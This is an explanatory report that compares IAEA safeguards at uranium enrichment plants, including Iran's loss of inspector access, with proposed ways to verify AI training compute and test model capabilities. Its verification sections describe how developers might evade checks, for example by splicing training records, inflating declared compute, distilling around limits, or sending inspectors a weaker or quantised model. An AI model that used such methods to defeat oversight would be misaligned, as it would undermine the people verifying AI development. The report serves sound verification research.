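The main weakness is the time between visits. With 4 to 14 visits a year, the average gap is between 91 and 26 days. If visits fall at random, the chance of at least one in a given 30-day period is about 28% with 4 visits a year and 68% with 14. The IAEA could instead visit once every calendar month, but after a visit on the 3rd the operator would know that no other was due until the next month. Some countries also do not allow visits at night, at weekends or on holidays, which gives the operator predictable periods without inspectors.

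In January 2023, inspectors found that Iran had changed the links between two cascades at Fordow without declaring it. In a passage quoted by Crisis Group, the IAEA complained that this undermined its ability to adapt its safeguards to the plant, and it began inspecting more often and intensively. The head of Iran's atomic energy organisation called the IAEA's report "incorrect". Iran was already openly enriching uranium to 60% in those cascades, so this case doesn't show how quickly visits would expose a plant that claimed to make only low-enriched uranium.

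### A unit that is supposed to be idle

The Princeton scenario of Goldston and colleagues is a hard test for occasional visits. In it, the operator of the 4-million-SWU model plant reports that one of its eight units is down for maintenance, then reconnects that unit's ten cascades to make weapons-grade uranium.

The operator would bring in uranium enriched to 5% through new connections in or near the hall. The outside instruments would still show empty pipes and unchanging cylinder weights, as they do during real maintenance. The other seven units would keep running and pass every test.

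Those seven units could supply enough 5% uranium for the altered unit to make 12 significant quantities a month. Ten days' stored product would raise that to 17. Output depends heavily on the stock of LEU. A plant with a single unit and one month's product in store would use up that stock in about three days, making 1.7 significant quantities. The operator of the large plant could convert all eight units and make 13 significant quantities in three days from a month's stock, but would then have no 5% uranium left to enrich.

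The altered unit's cascades have too few stages at the depleted end to strip such rich uranium thoroughly. Goldston and colleagues assume that the operator would be in too much of a hurry to add more stages and would simply collect the tails. By their figures, the last cascade would leave about 10 kg of tails enriched to 27.7% for every kilogram of 94% product. At 17 significant quantities a month, the tails alone would amount to more than 4.5 tonnes of HEU each month. An inspector in the hall could hardly miss the cylinders, pipes and new withdrawal stations.

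But the inspector might arrive too late. At full output the unit would make one significant quantity every 1.8 days. With 14 random visits a year, the average wait for the next visit is 26 days, long enough to make about 15 significant quantities. The prospect of a visit would deter a government that needed to keep its programme secret for months, but would do much less to deter one willing to be found out once it had the material.

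Inspectors could visit whenever an operator reported maintenance, but this would be a heavy burden at a plant that was still starting up or that serviced its units regularly. Goldston and colleagues therefore propose sensors that would help the IAEA decide which reports to investigate:

- **Seals on sampling ports.** An operator could use existing ports in the pipes to connect cascades in a new arrangement. Electronic seals on the critical ports would report any opening, and the operator would have to announce each use. An unusual number of openings in an idle unit would be suspicious.
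- **Hydrogen fluoride detectors.** If the operator cut new ports instead, commercial laser systems could detect the escaping gas along paths of more than 100 metres. A swipe would not look unusual at this stage, because the uranium would still have its normal enrichment.
- **Cameras that report changes.** Software would do automatically what inspectors do with the albums.
- **Neutron detectors.** A centrifuge holds too little uranium to give a strong neutron signal, but a cylinder containing kilograms of highly enriched UF6 gives a clear one. Inspectors could carry detectors on their visits. More speculatively, robots could take them round the plant or along overhead rails, and would also report if something blocked their way.

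If these sensors sent brief automatic signals every few hours, the IAEA could learn of the rebuilding before the unit made any HEU. Because few large plants are likely to be built soon, the authors suggest stationing inspectors close enough to arrive promptly. If the operator refused them entry or they found serious misuse, the director general could call a meeting of the IAEA's governing board within hours.

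All this is a proposal, and the sensors would need testing in a working plant. For example, leaks during routine cylinder changes might set off the hydrogen fluoride detectors. The scenario is also simplified. The paper describing it stresses that its figures give only a qualitative sense of the danger. It says the whole process might be possible in days, but does not calculate how long the re-piping would take.

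### What operators object to

Operators worry most about what a visitor could learn, and a visitor could learn something from the pipework even with every casing closed. In the model plant, eleven stages enrich natural uranium from 0.71% to 5.05% U-235. An inspector who counted the stages could calculate that each one multiplies the ratio of U-235 to U-238 by about 1.2. That figure would help a competitor compare machines, but it would not show how to build one. Inspectors can reply that they need to recognise changes in the pipes, not take away a plan of them, which is why the photographs stay at the plant.

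The visits also take time and money. Laughter writes that by 2009 the 1983 approach was clearly going to be expensive at the much larger plants then under construction, and safeguards experts and operators had begun to update it. Goldston and colleagues argue that unattended instruments could save operators money, because product cylinders could leave without waiting for an inspector. Faster shipment would also reduce the stock of LEU available for misuse.

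Some plants are poorly suited to surprise visits. Laughter reports that at the Russian-designed plant in Shaanxi, the distances involved would make unannounced inspections ineffective, and the flexible pipework would let an operator easily bypass fixed monitors. The IAEA relies there on routine inspections, material accountancy, modified swipe sampling and SWU balances. Missing something there would matter less than elsewhere, because China is a recognised nuclear-weapon state.

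Urenco's experience suggests that a commercial operator can tolerate visits. Capenhurst and Gronau adopted all of the project's measures, and Capenhurst had grown to 5 million SWU a year by the end of 2008. This is good evidence that the visits did not seriously harm the business, but weaker evidence that inspectors learned nothing valuable, since a company might never find out if they had.

### Brazil's covered centrifuges

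At Resende, near Rio de Janeiro, a Brazilian state company was building a plant with centrifuges that the country's navy had designed. Laughter reports that they were said to have active magnetic bearings at both top and bottom, where other commercial designs had one. The IAEA wanted full visual access to the cascade hall, but Brazil wanted to keep the equipment behind covers, which would hide the outside of the machines as well as the inside.

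In the autumn of 2004, Brazil and the IAEA agreed that Brazil could cover the bearings in the first part of the plant. Inspectors would have a limited view of the cascades and compare it with baseline photographs that the operator kept under IAEA seal. They could not take any visual information away.

In return, IAEA inspectors could take swipes inside the hall, had full access to the feed and withdrawal stations, and received the results of laboratory measurements. Essentially all their inspections were unannounced. The agreement did not provide for radiation readings in the hall. At Aramar, Brazil's smaller pilot site, inspectors could swipe only the cylinders and the feed and withdrawal stations, but they could take extra radiation readings to make up for their restricted view.

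The settlement's value depended on where the covers went, because a cover over a pipe junction could hide the change an inspector came to find, while one over a bearing would hide little the inspector needed. The plant's size also made the compromise less risky. The four cascades of the first module would have a total capacity of about 30,000 SWU a year, so by Whitaker's rule of thumb they would need about two months to make enough HEU for one weapon from natural uranium. The settlement applied only to this first stage, and the two sides were to renegotiate it for the full plant, with casings redesigned to make inspection easier.

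### Iran after inspectors lost access

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026) describes how Iran reduced access in stages. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and a rule that requires early notice of new nuclear plants. Inspectors also lost access to the workshops where Iran made, assembled and tested centrifuges. They could still measure uranium at the declared enrichment plants but could no longer track how many centrifuges Iran had.

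On 12 June 2025 Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. The IAEA planned to inspect it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that morning, and the United States joined on 22 June. By the end of June the IAEA had decided to withdraw all its inspectors. In July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo that September on steps for resuming inspections, but in November Iran declared the agreement terminated. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026.

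The IAEA's last estimate of Iran's enriched uranium, for 13 June 2025, was 9,874.9 kg. This included 440.9 kg enriched up to 60%. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of that, and the IAEA estimated the remaining 8 kg from Iran's information and the plants' past performance. At 60%, the 440.9 kg would contain about 265 kg of U-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

A year later, the IAEA could not give the size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's stockpile. It had lost what it calls continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where the material is and what has happened to it. Inspectors lose continuity on a small scale whenever a seal comes off a cylinder, but they can then measure the cylinder again. In Iran they could not reach the cylinders. The agency's guidelines call for monthly checks of HEU, according to The Journal's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether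 Iran has suspended all uranium enrichment*, so about 17 checks were overdue by November 2026.

Satellite pictures were a poor substitute for inspections. They showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%, but could not show what the vehicles carried or whether the uranium was still inside.

Losing track of the centrifuges makes the missing uranium more worrying. The formula for separative work gives about 60 SWU for turning the 60% uranium into enough 90% uranium for one weapon, if the tails are 20% enriched, compared with 5,000 SWU when starting from natural uranium. A small hidden plant could do that much work, and the IAEA has had no access to Iran's centrifuge workshops since 2021.

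The old measurements would become useful again if inspectors returned and found the cylinders. Finding the complete stock would be strong evidence against diversion, but a shortfall would be much harder to interpret, because the bombing might have destroyed or buried some of the uranium and Iran might have moved the rest. Working out the number of centrifuges would be harder still, since inspectors have no comparable record of what the workshops produced.

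Iran told the IAEA in February 2026 that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Its concern is understandable, because an inspector's report on where the uranium is could help an attacker choose a target. The IAEA maintains that a country cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. It has also offered a limited compromise for the Isfahan plant, under which it would first examine the design information elsewhere, such as at the Tehran headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organisation.

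By late 2026 this had produced little. The only inspections in the latest quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power station (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany said there was no technical obstacle to inspecting the bombed sites. The IAEA's report of 13 November urged Iran to take "incremental steps" towards access (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). The agency still did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026).

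## Accounting for the computing power used to train AI models

Inspectors who lose track of uranium can still weigh it if they find it later. A finished computation leaves nothing to weigh, so to find out how much computing power was used to train an AI model, inspectors would need records made during the training and ways of testing those records afterwards.

Governments have already written compute thresholds into their rules. The European Union's AI Act sets one at about 10^25 FLOP for general-purpose models with systemic risk, and a US executive order used 10^26 FLOP until it was revoked in 2025. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) point out in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that both relied on developers to report their own totals. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) set out an early design for checking such reports, even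 between rival states. The design combines a register of chips, records of what each chip did and a way of recomputing small parts of a training run.

### Two estimates of the same total

An inspector can estimate training compute from the model or from the machines. The estimate from the model is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the word fragments that make up its training text. To process one token, a computer does one multiplication and one addition for each weight. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations per weight, for a total of about six. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and took about 3.8 × 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) to train, which implies about 15.6 trillion tokens.

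Some newer models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so the formula should include only the parameters used. Kimi K2, a Chinese model, has about a trillion parameters but uses only about 32 billion for each token. Counting them all would overstate its training compute about thirtyfold.

The estimate from the machines is

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

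Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful operations. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second. At an assumed utilisation of 40%, each chip would perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, and the run would take about 67 days. If the declared dates implied a very different length, an inspector would want to know why.

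At the same speed, 100,000 chips together perform 4 × 10^19 useful operations a second. They would reach 10^26 FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

A published total does not show how the developer divided the computation between parameters and data. A run of 10^26 FLOP could mean 400 billion parameters and 42 trillion tokens, or 2 trillion parameters and 8.3 trillion tokens. But a rival who learned either number from another source could calculate the other. An inspector who knew both the total and the chips' running time could also calculate utilisation, a measure of how well the developer runs its machines. Like the average output of a centrifuge, that figure would interest a competitor but would not let anyone copy the technology.

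### A balance of chip-hours

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how a developer could prove that it had not trained a model above a threshold. The developer would account for every task its data centres had run, and show that none contributed to such a model and that the tasks add up to the data centres' full capacity.

Accounting for the computing power used to train AI models requires a complete list of chips. Shavit proposes that an international body follow each chip from the factory to its owner and enter its serial number in a directory. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories could make chips advanced enough for efficient training, so the body would have few to watch. Owners would report sales and losses, and inspectors would visit randomly chosen chips to confirm that the owner still had them. The directory would not include chips sold before it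 began or any data centre that a country had hidden.

Running time is fairly easy to record. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, suggest electricity meters on the supply to each server, with cameras and tamper-evident packaging to protect them. A month's account for 100,000 chips might then look like this, with assumed figures throughout:

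| Entry | Chip-hours (millions) |
|---|---|
| Available (100,000 chips × 720 hours) | 72.0 |
| Declared training run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 34.7 |
| Answering users | 25.0 |
| Small experiments | 7.0 |
| Idle or under repair | 4.3 |
| Unexplained | 1.0 |

The last row corresponds to the material unaccounted for at an enrichment plant. A million chip-hours at the assumed speed is 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, well under any threshold so far, but twelve such months would add up to 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the European threshold.

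Ruling out a hidden run by subtraction alone gets harder as the number of chips grows. A million chips running for a year at this speed perform about 1.26 × 10^28 useful FLOP. To rule out a hidden run of 10^26 FLOP, inspectors would have to account for the chips' work to within 0.8%. For 10^25 FLOP, it would be 0.08%. Even the 0.2% error that the IAEA expects in a uranium balance could hide 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

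No AI balance is likely to come near that accuracy soon, because inspectors have no simple way to measure how fast a chip is working. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation ranges from under 1% to around 90%, depending on the task, the hardware and the programming, and that about 50% is common in training. Suppose the developer in the table claimed 40% for its training run but achieved 45%. The run would need 3.9 million fewer chip-hours than claimed, and the developer could use the spare hours for another 6 × 10^24 FLOP every month.

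Inspectors could guard against this by assuming the highest plausible utilisation. An honest developer who reached only 40% would then be unable to account for 3.9 million chip-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest basing the assumption on what similar data centres have achieved, and even helping developers to reach that level. They acknowledge that such help would transfer technology, but argue that the possible gains are limited.

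Repeated operations cause another discrepancy. Chips often calculate the same intermediate result twice because storing it would take too much memory. In an example from Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2024), a developer declares a run of 10^25 FLOP but the chips perform 1.5 × 10^25. An inspector who estimated operations from electricity use would find 50% more than the developer declared. The extra operations could come from honest repetition or from training a second model. A treaty could cap the amount of repetition, but a strict cap would make training less efficient.

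Electricity use is only a rough guide to the amount of computation, because the energy per operation depends on numerical precision, memory traffic, and temperature. Meta noticed that Llama 3's training speed varied by 1 to 2% with the time of day, which is more than the 0.8% in the calculation above. Inspectors could instead check whether power use over time matches the pattern expected from a declared task. Scher and Thiergart expect that tasks will be hard to classify this way when a well-resourced state is trying to disguise them.

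A developer could also inflate the amount of computing it declares by listing the same task twice or submitting a program full of useless operations that the chips never performed. Baker and colleagues propose searching the declarations for near-duplicates and the programs for unused calculations. They consider the second search harder. Scientific work such as climate modelling runs on the same chips and would need separate checks.

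Inspectors would have fewer chips to count if some were physically unable to take part in a large training run. Chips must constantly exchange corrections to the weights during training, but they need to send only a little text to answer a user. Scher and Thiergart suggest grouping chips, perhaps 128 at a time, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (2026) argues that the work of answering users divides naturally into separate compartments, that training the most advanced models cannot be divided this way, and that a data centre could prove which kind of work it does without revealing the work itself.

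Without such limits, inspectors would have to add up the accounts of many sites. Twenty data centres with 5,000 chips each have as many chips as the one in the table, and developers are getting better at training a single model across several locations.

### Sampling the chips

Under Shavit's design, inspectors would look for a hidden training run directly, rather than infer it from computing power left unexplained after subtraction. At random moments, each chip's built-in software would copy the part of the model's weights in its memory and calculate a hash of the copy. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters the copy and can't be used to reconstruct it. The developer would keep the copy and give the inspectors the hash. When inspectors picked that chip, the developer would have to produce the matching copy, along with training records showing how the weights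 were produced.

Inspectors would need to check very few chips to catch a large training run. Suppose a developer with a million chips trains a model to the limit, then spends another 10^26 FLOP on it over the next year. The extra training occupies about 0.8% of the chips. If a chip makes a copy every ten days on average, it has a 95% chance of making at least one in a month. A randomly chosen chip therefore has about a 0.75% chance of holding incriminating evidence. By Shavit's formula, inspecting about 25 chips a month would give a 90% chance of catching the developer within the year. Copies from before the model reached the limit do not count as evidence, because the developer might have stopped there.

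Inspectors have to sample more chips to catch smaller training runs. For an owner of 100,000 H100 chips, Shavit calculates that they would have to sample 60 chips a year to catch a run of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, 771 for one of about 10^25, and 24,300 for one the size of GPT-3, which took 3 × 10^23 in 2020. To find a 10^25 FLOP run anywhere in the world, he estimates that inspectors would have to check about 232,000 chips a year, assuming a world total of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The number of inspectors needed rises in proportion to the world's total computing capacity.

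All this depends on the software in the chip. An owner with unlimited access to a chip can probably defeat its protections, though Shavit expects most such attacks to leave physical damage that an inspector would see. The software would also have to determine which part of the memory holds weights and whether the chip is training a model. Until someone solves that problem, Shavit would exempt some chips from the system, which a developer could misuse.

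### Recomputing parts of a declared run

If the developer produces training records for the chip, the inspector still has to find out whether they are genuine. Repeating the whole run would take as much computing power as the original and might prove nothing, because, as *SciCheck* (2026) explains, two honest runs that start from different random weights end with different but equally valid weights. Rerunning a short stretch from a known starting point, however, gives nearly the same result each time.

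Shavit therefore adapted proof-of-learning, a method that other researchers had designed for settling who owns a model:

1. Before training, the developer gives the inspectors hashes of the starting weights, the training program and the data in the order of use.
2. During training, the developer regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of all the weights.
3. Afterwards, the inspectors choose some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random.
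4. A computer starts from the earlier checkpoint of each pair, repeats the training steps with the recorded data, and compares the result with the later checkpoint.

The hashes do the same job as the electronic mailbox at an enrichment plant.

If 1% of the stretches between checkpoints are false, checking 300 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. But a developer might join the records of two different runs, so that only the stretch at the join is false. In a run of 10,000 stretches, 300 checks would have a 3% chance of finding it. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend running tests that take little computing power on every stretch. One test looks for a sudden jump in the weights. Another checks whether the model's memorization is strongest for the data it was supposedly just trained on.

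A dishonest developer could also tamper with the program so that, instead of training, it copies ready-made weights from a file labelled as training data. Rerunning that part of the program would reproduce the weights exactly, so inspectors would have to confirm that the program really does training. Researchers have found ways to fool earlier versions of proof-of-learning. Baker and colleagues say that the current defences have had only limited testing and that new attacks remain possible.

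Rounding can make honest results differ. In 16-bit arithmetic, 65,504 − 65,504 + 1 equals 1 if the computer does the subtraction first. If it first adds 1 to −65,504, the sum rounds back to −65,504 and the answer is 0. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) gave two Nvidia chips the same small multiplication, and one returned 0 while the other returned 0.0020. Such differences accumulate during training, and a cheat could try to pass off false results that fall within whatever tolerance the inspectors allow.

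Their system, Hawkeye, works out the order in which a chip adds numbers and how it rounds them, then simulates both on an ordinary processor. It exactly reproduced large matrix multiplications, the main operation in training, for three Nvidia chip designs. The inspector has to know which chip the developer used. Developers could instead force their chips to calculate in a fixed order. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that this slowed the training of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s by 1.6 to 8.2%.

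In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) tested a full system on models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters. The system takes a quick fingerprint of the weights at every training step and repeats 1% of the steps, chosen at random. In their tests, it detected nearly all insertions, removals and substitutions of training data large enough to corrupt a model. With the system, training the largest model took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory.

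This is good evidence that the method works, but only at a very small scale. Liu and Sharma measured the extra time over 100 million tokens, which for their largest model is about 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP. Training Llama 3.1 took 30 million times as much. Their system includes a disguised program on the developer's computer and assumes that the developer cannot alter or imitate it. That assumption may be reasonable for checking scientific papers, the system's intended use, but not for checking a government with its own codebreakers. The overhead could matter too, since Shavit thought developers would accept 1% much more readily than 20%.

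### Keeping the weights and data hidden

Repeating a stretch of training requires the weights, the data and the program, which the developer wants to protect. Researchers have proposed three ways for inspectors to learn the result without seeing this material.

**Trusted hardware.** Some chips, including Nvidia's recent ones, can run a program in a sealed part of the processor, encrypt its data, and issue a signed statement identifying the program that ran. The industry calls this confidential computing. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, thinks it is probably good enough for commercial models but would not trust it with state secrets, because its designers did not build it to resist the United States or China. A country would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, which may be in the rival country. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that new chips designed for treaty verification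 would take six to ten years to develop and install.

**Cryptographic proofs.** A zero-knowledge proof shows an inspector that a calculation was correct without revealing the numbers in it. The developer first commits to the hidden numbers, for example with a hash, and then answers random mathematical challenges, which it would almost certainly fail if the calculation were wrong. No one has to trust a chip, and checking a proof typically takes seconds or less.

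Producing the proof is the expensive part. In 2023, Garg, Goel and colleagues, in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, described general-purpose methods as extremely impractical for training. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, collected the latest results, which come from different systems and are not directly comparable:

| What the developer proves | Parameters | Time on one chip |
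|---|---|---|
| The model processed 2,048 tokens correctly | 13 billion | About 13 minutes |
| One step of fine-tuning was correct | 3–13 billion | 2–4 minutes |
| The finished weights achieve a claimed result on 512 tokens | 13 billion | About 2 minutes |

Fine-tuning here means training a small add-on to a finished model. Proving one step takes about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that rate, proving 300 steps out of a million would add 30% to the run's computing time.

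The last row comes from *zkLLMPoT* (2026). Its method examines only the finished weights, so it takes no longer for a long training run than for a short one, but it would not reveal how much compute the developer had used. It also treats the model's architecture as public, which many developers would not accept.

Much of the expense comes from translating the chip's rounded arithmetic into the exact arithmetic that most proofs require. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose avoiding this translation by having the developer repeat a challenged step on ordinary chips. The proof would then only check randomly chosen numbers from the results against hashes made during training. An independent device on the network cables would confirm that the training took place. The researchers estimate that this would add 2 to 10% to the cost of training a model like Llama 3.1, or $2–10 million on a $100 million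 run, not counting the cost of the proofs.

Those estimates are for a system that nobody has built. In June 2026 its designers expected a working prototype to take about 36 months and listed thirteen unsolved problems. The design does not yet cover training across several data centres, models that use only part of their weights at a time, or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task.

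Both sides could instead set up a jointly trusted cluster, a small group of chips with no connection to the outside world. The developer would bring the data for the chosen stretches of training, and the cluster would check them against the earlier hashes and repeat the training. Only the verdict would leave the cluster. At the earlier speed, 1,000 chips could repeat 1% of a 10^26-operation run in 29 days.

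Each side would worry that the other had tampered with the chips. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a draft by Cankaya from MIRI, suggests a system that doesn't need chips both sides trust. Devices on the data centre's cables would hash the traffic. Later, in a sealed room, computers from both sides would repeat the same randomly chosen tasks and compare their answers. Guards and cameras would watch the equipment. Cankaya wants the system to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, but these are goals, not measurements.

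He also warns that a mismatch could come from cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray that changed one digit in memory. The two sides would have to agree in advance how to investigate, as the IAEA does when uranium accounts don't balance.

A joint cluster looks like the most practical of the three for a treaty between rivals, because it needs neither new chips nor faster proofs. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude that a similar combination of monitoring devices in data centres and a jointly verified centre for the checks might be possible within a few years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart also expect most of the methods they studied to need years of research.

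### Where compute is a poor measure of danger

Better centrifuges make each SWU cheaper but don't reduce the number of SWU needed for a weapon. Training compute has no such fixed relation to what a model can do, but MIRI called training compute a "useful, though imperfect, proxy" for capability in a 2026 summary of Scher and Thiergart's report.

Better algorithms let developers achieve the same ability with less compute. If these improvements halved the compute needed every year, a model that first took 10^26 FLOP to train would take 1.25 × 10^25 three years later. A fixed limit on training compute would then allow models it was meant to prevent. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that such progress may be rapid, so that their proposals would still work if it were.

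Developers can also get around a limit on training compute by distillation, which means training a small model on a large model's answers so that it acquires some of the large one's ability. If a model with 400 billion parameters writes a trillion tokens of answers, at about two operations per parameter for each token, it uses 8 × 10^23 FLOP. Training a model with 30 billion parameters on those answers takes another 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP. The total is about 1% of 10^26 FLOP. A treaty could add the large model's training compute to the small one's, but inspectors would have to find out where the training data came from. A developer could also start from weights that someone else had published and use computing power only for the further training.

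Developers also use compute after the main training run. In reinforcement learning, generating 10 trillion tokens of attempts with a 400-billion-parameter model would take 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and training the model on all of them would take another 2.4 × 10^25. A rule that covered only the main run would miss both steps. Generating the attempts looks much like answering users, so it is harder to identify from outside.

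A finished model can do better on difficult problems if it has more time to work on them. Writing 100,000 tokens of reasoning instead of 1,000 uses a hundred times as much compute on the problem but doesn't change the model's training total. Scher and Thiergart accept that future agreements may have to cover reinforcement learning and everyday use. Cankaya goes further and argues that totals are too coarse to enforce most of the rules governments might want. He would have inspectors keep evidence of every task a data centre runs and check a sample.

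Shavit defends compute limits on the grounds that the most worrying models are likely to be near the frontier, where developers train at the largest scale. New abilities will often appear there first, and a limit would give governments time to prepare before those abilities became cheap. He also argues that small violations matter little, because models improve slowly as compute increases, so a developer who secretly used less than twice the permitted amount might gain little.

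This is a good argument for using compute to decide which models need closer attention, but a weaker one for treating every model below the limit as safe. Shavit suggests rules that combine several measurements. For example, if more than a certain amount of compute was used to train a model in programming by reinforcement learning, the model might also have to stay below a certain score on a test of its abilities.

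Governments could also lower the limit as algorithms improved, but the checks would become harder. If the limit fell to an eighth of 10^26 after three years, inspectors would have to sample about eight times as many chips, and a balance for a million chips would need an accuracy of 0.1%. Eventually the limit would cover training runs small enough to do on unregistered chips, including those in home computers. Shavit would not extend the checks that far, because it would mean monitoring what private citizens do on their own machines.

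## Testing what an AI model can do without seeing its weights

A limit on training compute can miss a model that owes its ability to better algorithms or to another model's answers. Inspectors could instead test the finished model, much as they measure the enrichment of the uranium that leaves a centrifuge plant. They would check the property that the rule limits and leave the technology closed. The procedure has five steps:

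1. The parties agree which ability to limit, which tasks measure it and what score is too high.
2. The inspectors confirm that the model under test is the one the developer trained or offers to users.
3. They draw out as much of the model's ability as they can.
4. They score the results.
5. They report only what the rule requires, which may be no more than "below the limit" or "above it".

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart consider the second step and the protection of both sides' secrets nearly solved in theory for simple tests. They doubt that existing chips are secure enough for use between rival states. They worry more about whether the tests measure what they should. MIRI wrote in 2026 that the abilities of AI models were still advancing faster than evaluators' means of testing them.

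### Turning a rule into a score

Iran's 2015 agreement limited enrichment to 3.67%, which any competent laboratory can check. But AI developers usually describe limits on a model's ability in words. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic placed the model between the two but said it was somewhat uncertain.

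A company may make such a judgement about its own product, but rival governments would want a set of tasks and a threshold score. Suppose they agree on 1,000 tasks and forbid any model that succeeds at half or more of them. The standard error for a model near the limit would be about 1.6 percentage points, or 3% of its score. That relative error is smaller than the target for a handheld gamma detector measuring a cylinder of enriched uranium.

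This error accounts only for chance in which of many similar tasks were selected. How the inspectors present the questions can matter more. In *Attestable Audits*, which proposes a way to certify test results, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) gave the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 questions from a general-knowledge test. It answered 58.9% correctly, compared with a published score of 66.7%. They attribute the difference to the prompt, the text that the model receives, which in the published test included five worked examples. If the legal limit were 60%, whether the same weights were legal would depend on which of the two tests the inspectors used.

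The number of attempts also affects the result. A model that solves a task in 10% of attempts has an 88% chance of solving it at least once in 20 independent attempts. A user who can recognise a correct answer, for example by running the program that the model wrote, would keep trying until one worked. The agreement would therefore have to specify the number of attempts, the time allowed and the tools, such as web search. A model's score depends on these conditions, whereas the enrichment of a uranium sample is the same whichever instrument an inspector uses.

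Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes two Soviet missiles with identical first stages. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned only one of them, and inspectors told the two apart by their neutron emissions. A file of weights emits nothing comparable, so inspectors have to run the model to learn anything about its abilities.

### Checking that it is the right model

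A dishonest developer could present a weaker model for testing. Inspectors can detect this by comparing hashes of the weights, the same kind of short fingerprint that protects training records. If the hash taken at the test matches the one taken in the data centre that serves users, the weights are the same, and the inspectors have not had to see them. Inspectors can also compare the hash with that of the final weights in the training records they have checked, which ties the model to a declared training run. These checks require trusted hardware or a jointly guarded computer, since a developer could otherwise hash one file and run another.

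Requiring a matching hash may be too strict, because developers often modify a model between outside testing and release, and many of the changes are harmless. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a secure record of every change, so a developer could show the released model differs from the tested one in only a few respects. The hash should also cover the program that runs the model, because different instructions or tools can change what the same weights do.

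Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype that combines the identity check with the test. The developer and the inspectors each send encrypted files to a sealed part of a processor, which runs the test and releases one overall result. A signed statement in a public log links that result to hashes of the model, the test program and the questions. Users can later check that the model answering them is the one that produced that result.

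The prototype cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on an ordinary AI chip, and produced fewer than two tokens a second. At that rate, answering 1,000 tasks at 2,000 tokens each would cost $116 but take nearly 13 days on one machine. Schnabl and colleagues expect the cost to fall to about five times that of an ordinary chip once AI chips with the same protection are used.

Memory was a more awkward problem, because the model fit only after they quantised it, which means rounding its weights to fewer digits. This lowered its score from 58.9% to 51.4%. An inspector can use the log to prove that the quantised model came from the original, but would underestimate the original's score by 7.5 percentage points if they accepted the quantised model's score instead.

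### Identifying a model from its answers

Inspectors who can only send questions to an online service can still look for signs that one model has been substituted for another. Researchers developed most of the methods to protect customers from such substitutions. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), which proposes a check based on one-token answers, cites an earlier finding that 11 of 31 commercial services running Llama models gave answers statistically incompatible with the genuine weights. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined 24 endpoints, or points of access to a particular model, run by unofficial resellers. The "GPT-5" sold by two of the resellers resembled Chinese models.

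*KBF* (2026) describes another method, which tests a model on facts near the limit of what it can recall, where models differ in what they get right. The method detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved a seller a worthwhile amount of money, and raised no false alarms on genuine models. Detecting all 155 is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 98%, which would still be good enough for most inspections.

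A provider determined to cheat is harder to catch. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues report that programs trained to recognise a model's writing were right about 98% of the time when distinguishing different models, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, when distinguishing a model from its quantised version. A provider could also recognise the inspectors' questions and send only those to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that tries to prevent this by using ordinary questions, once each, so that the check looks like normal use.

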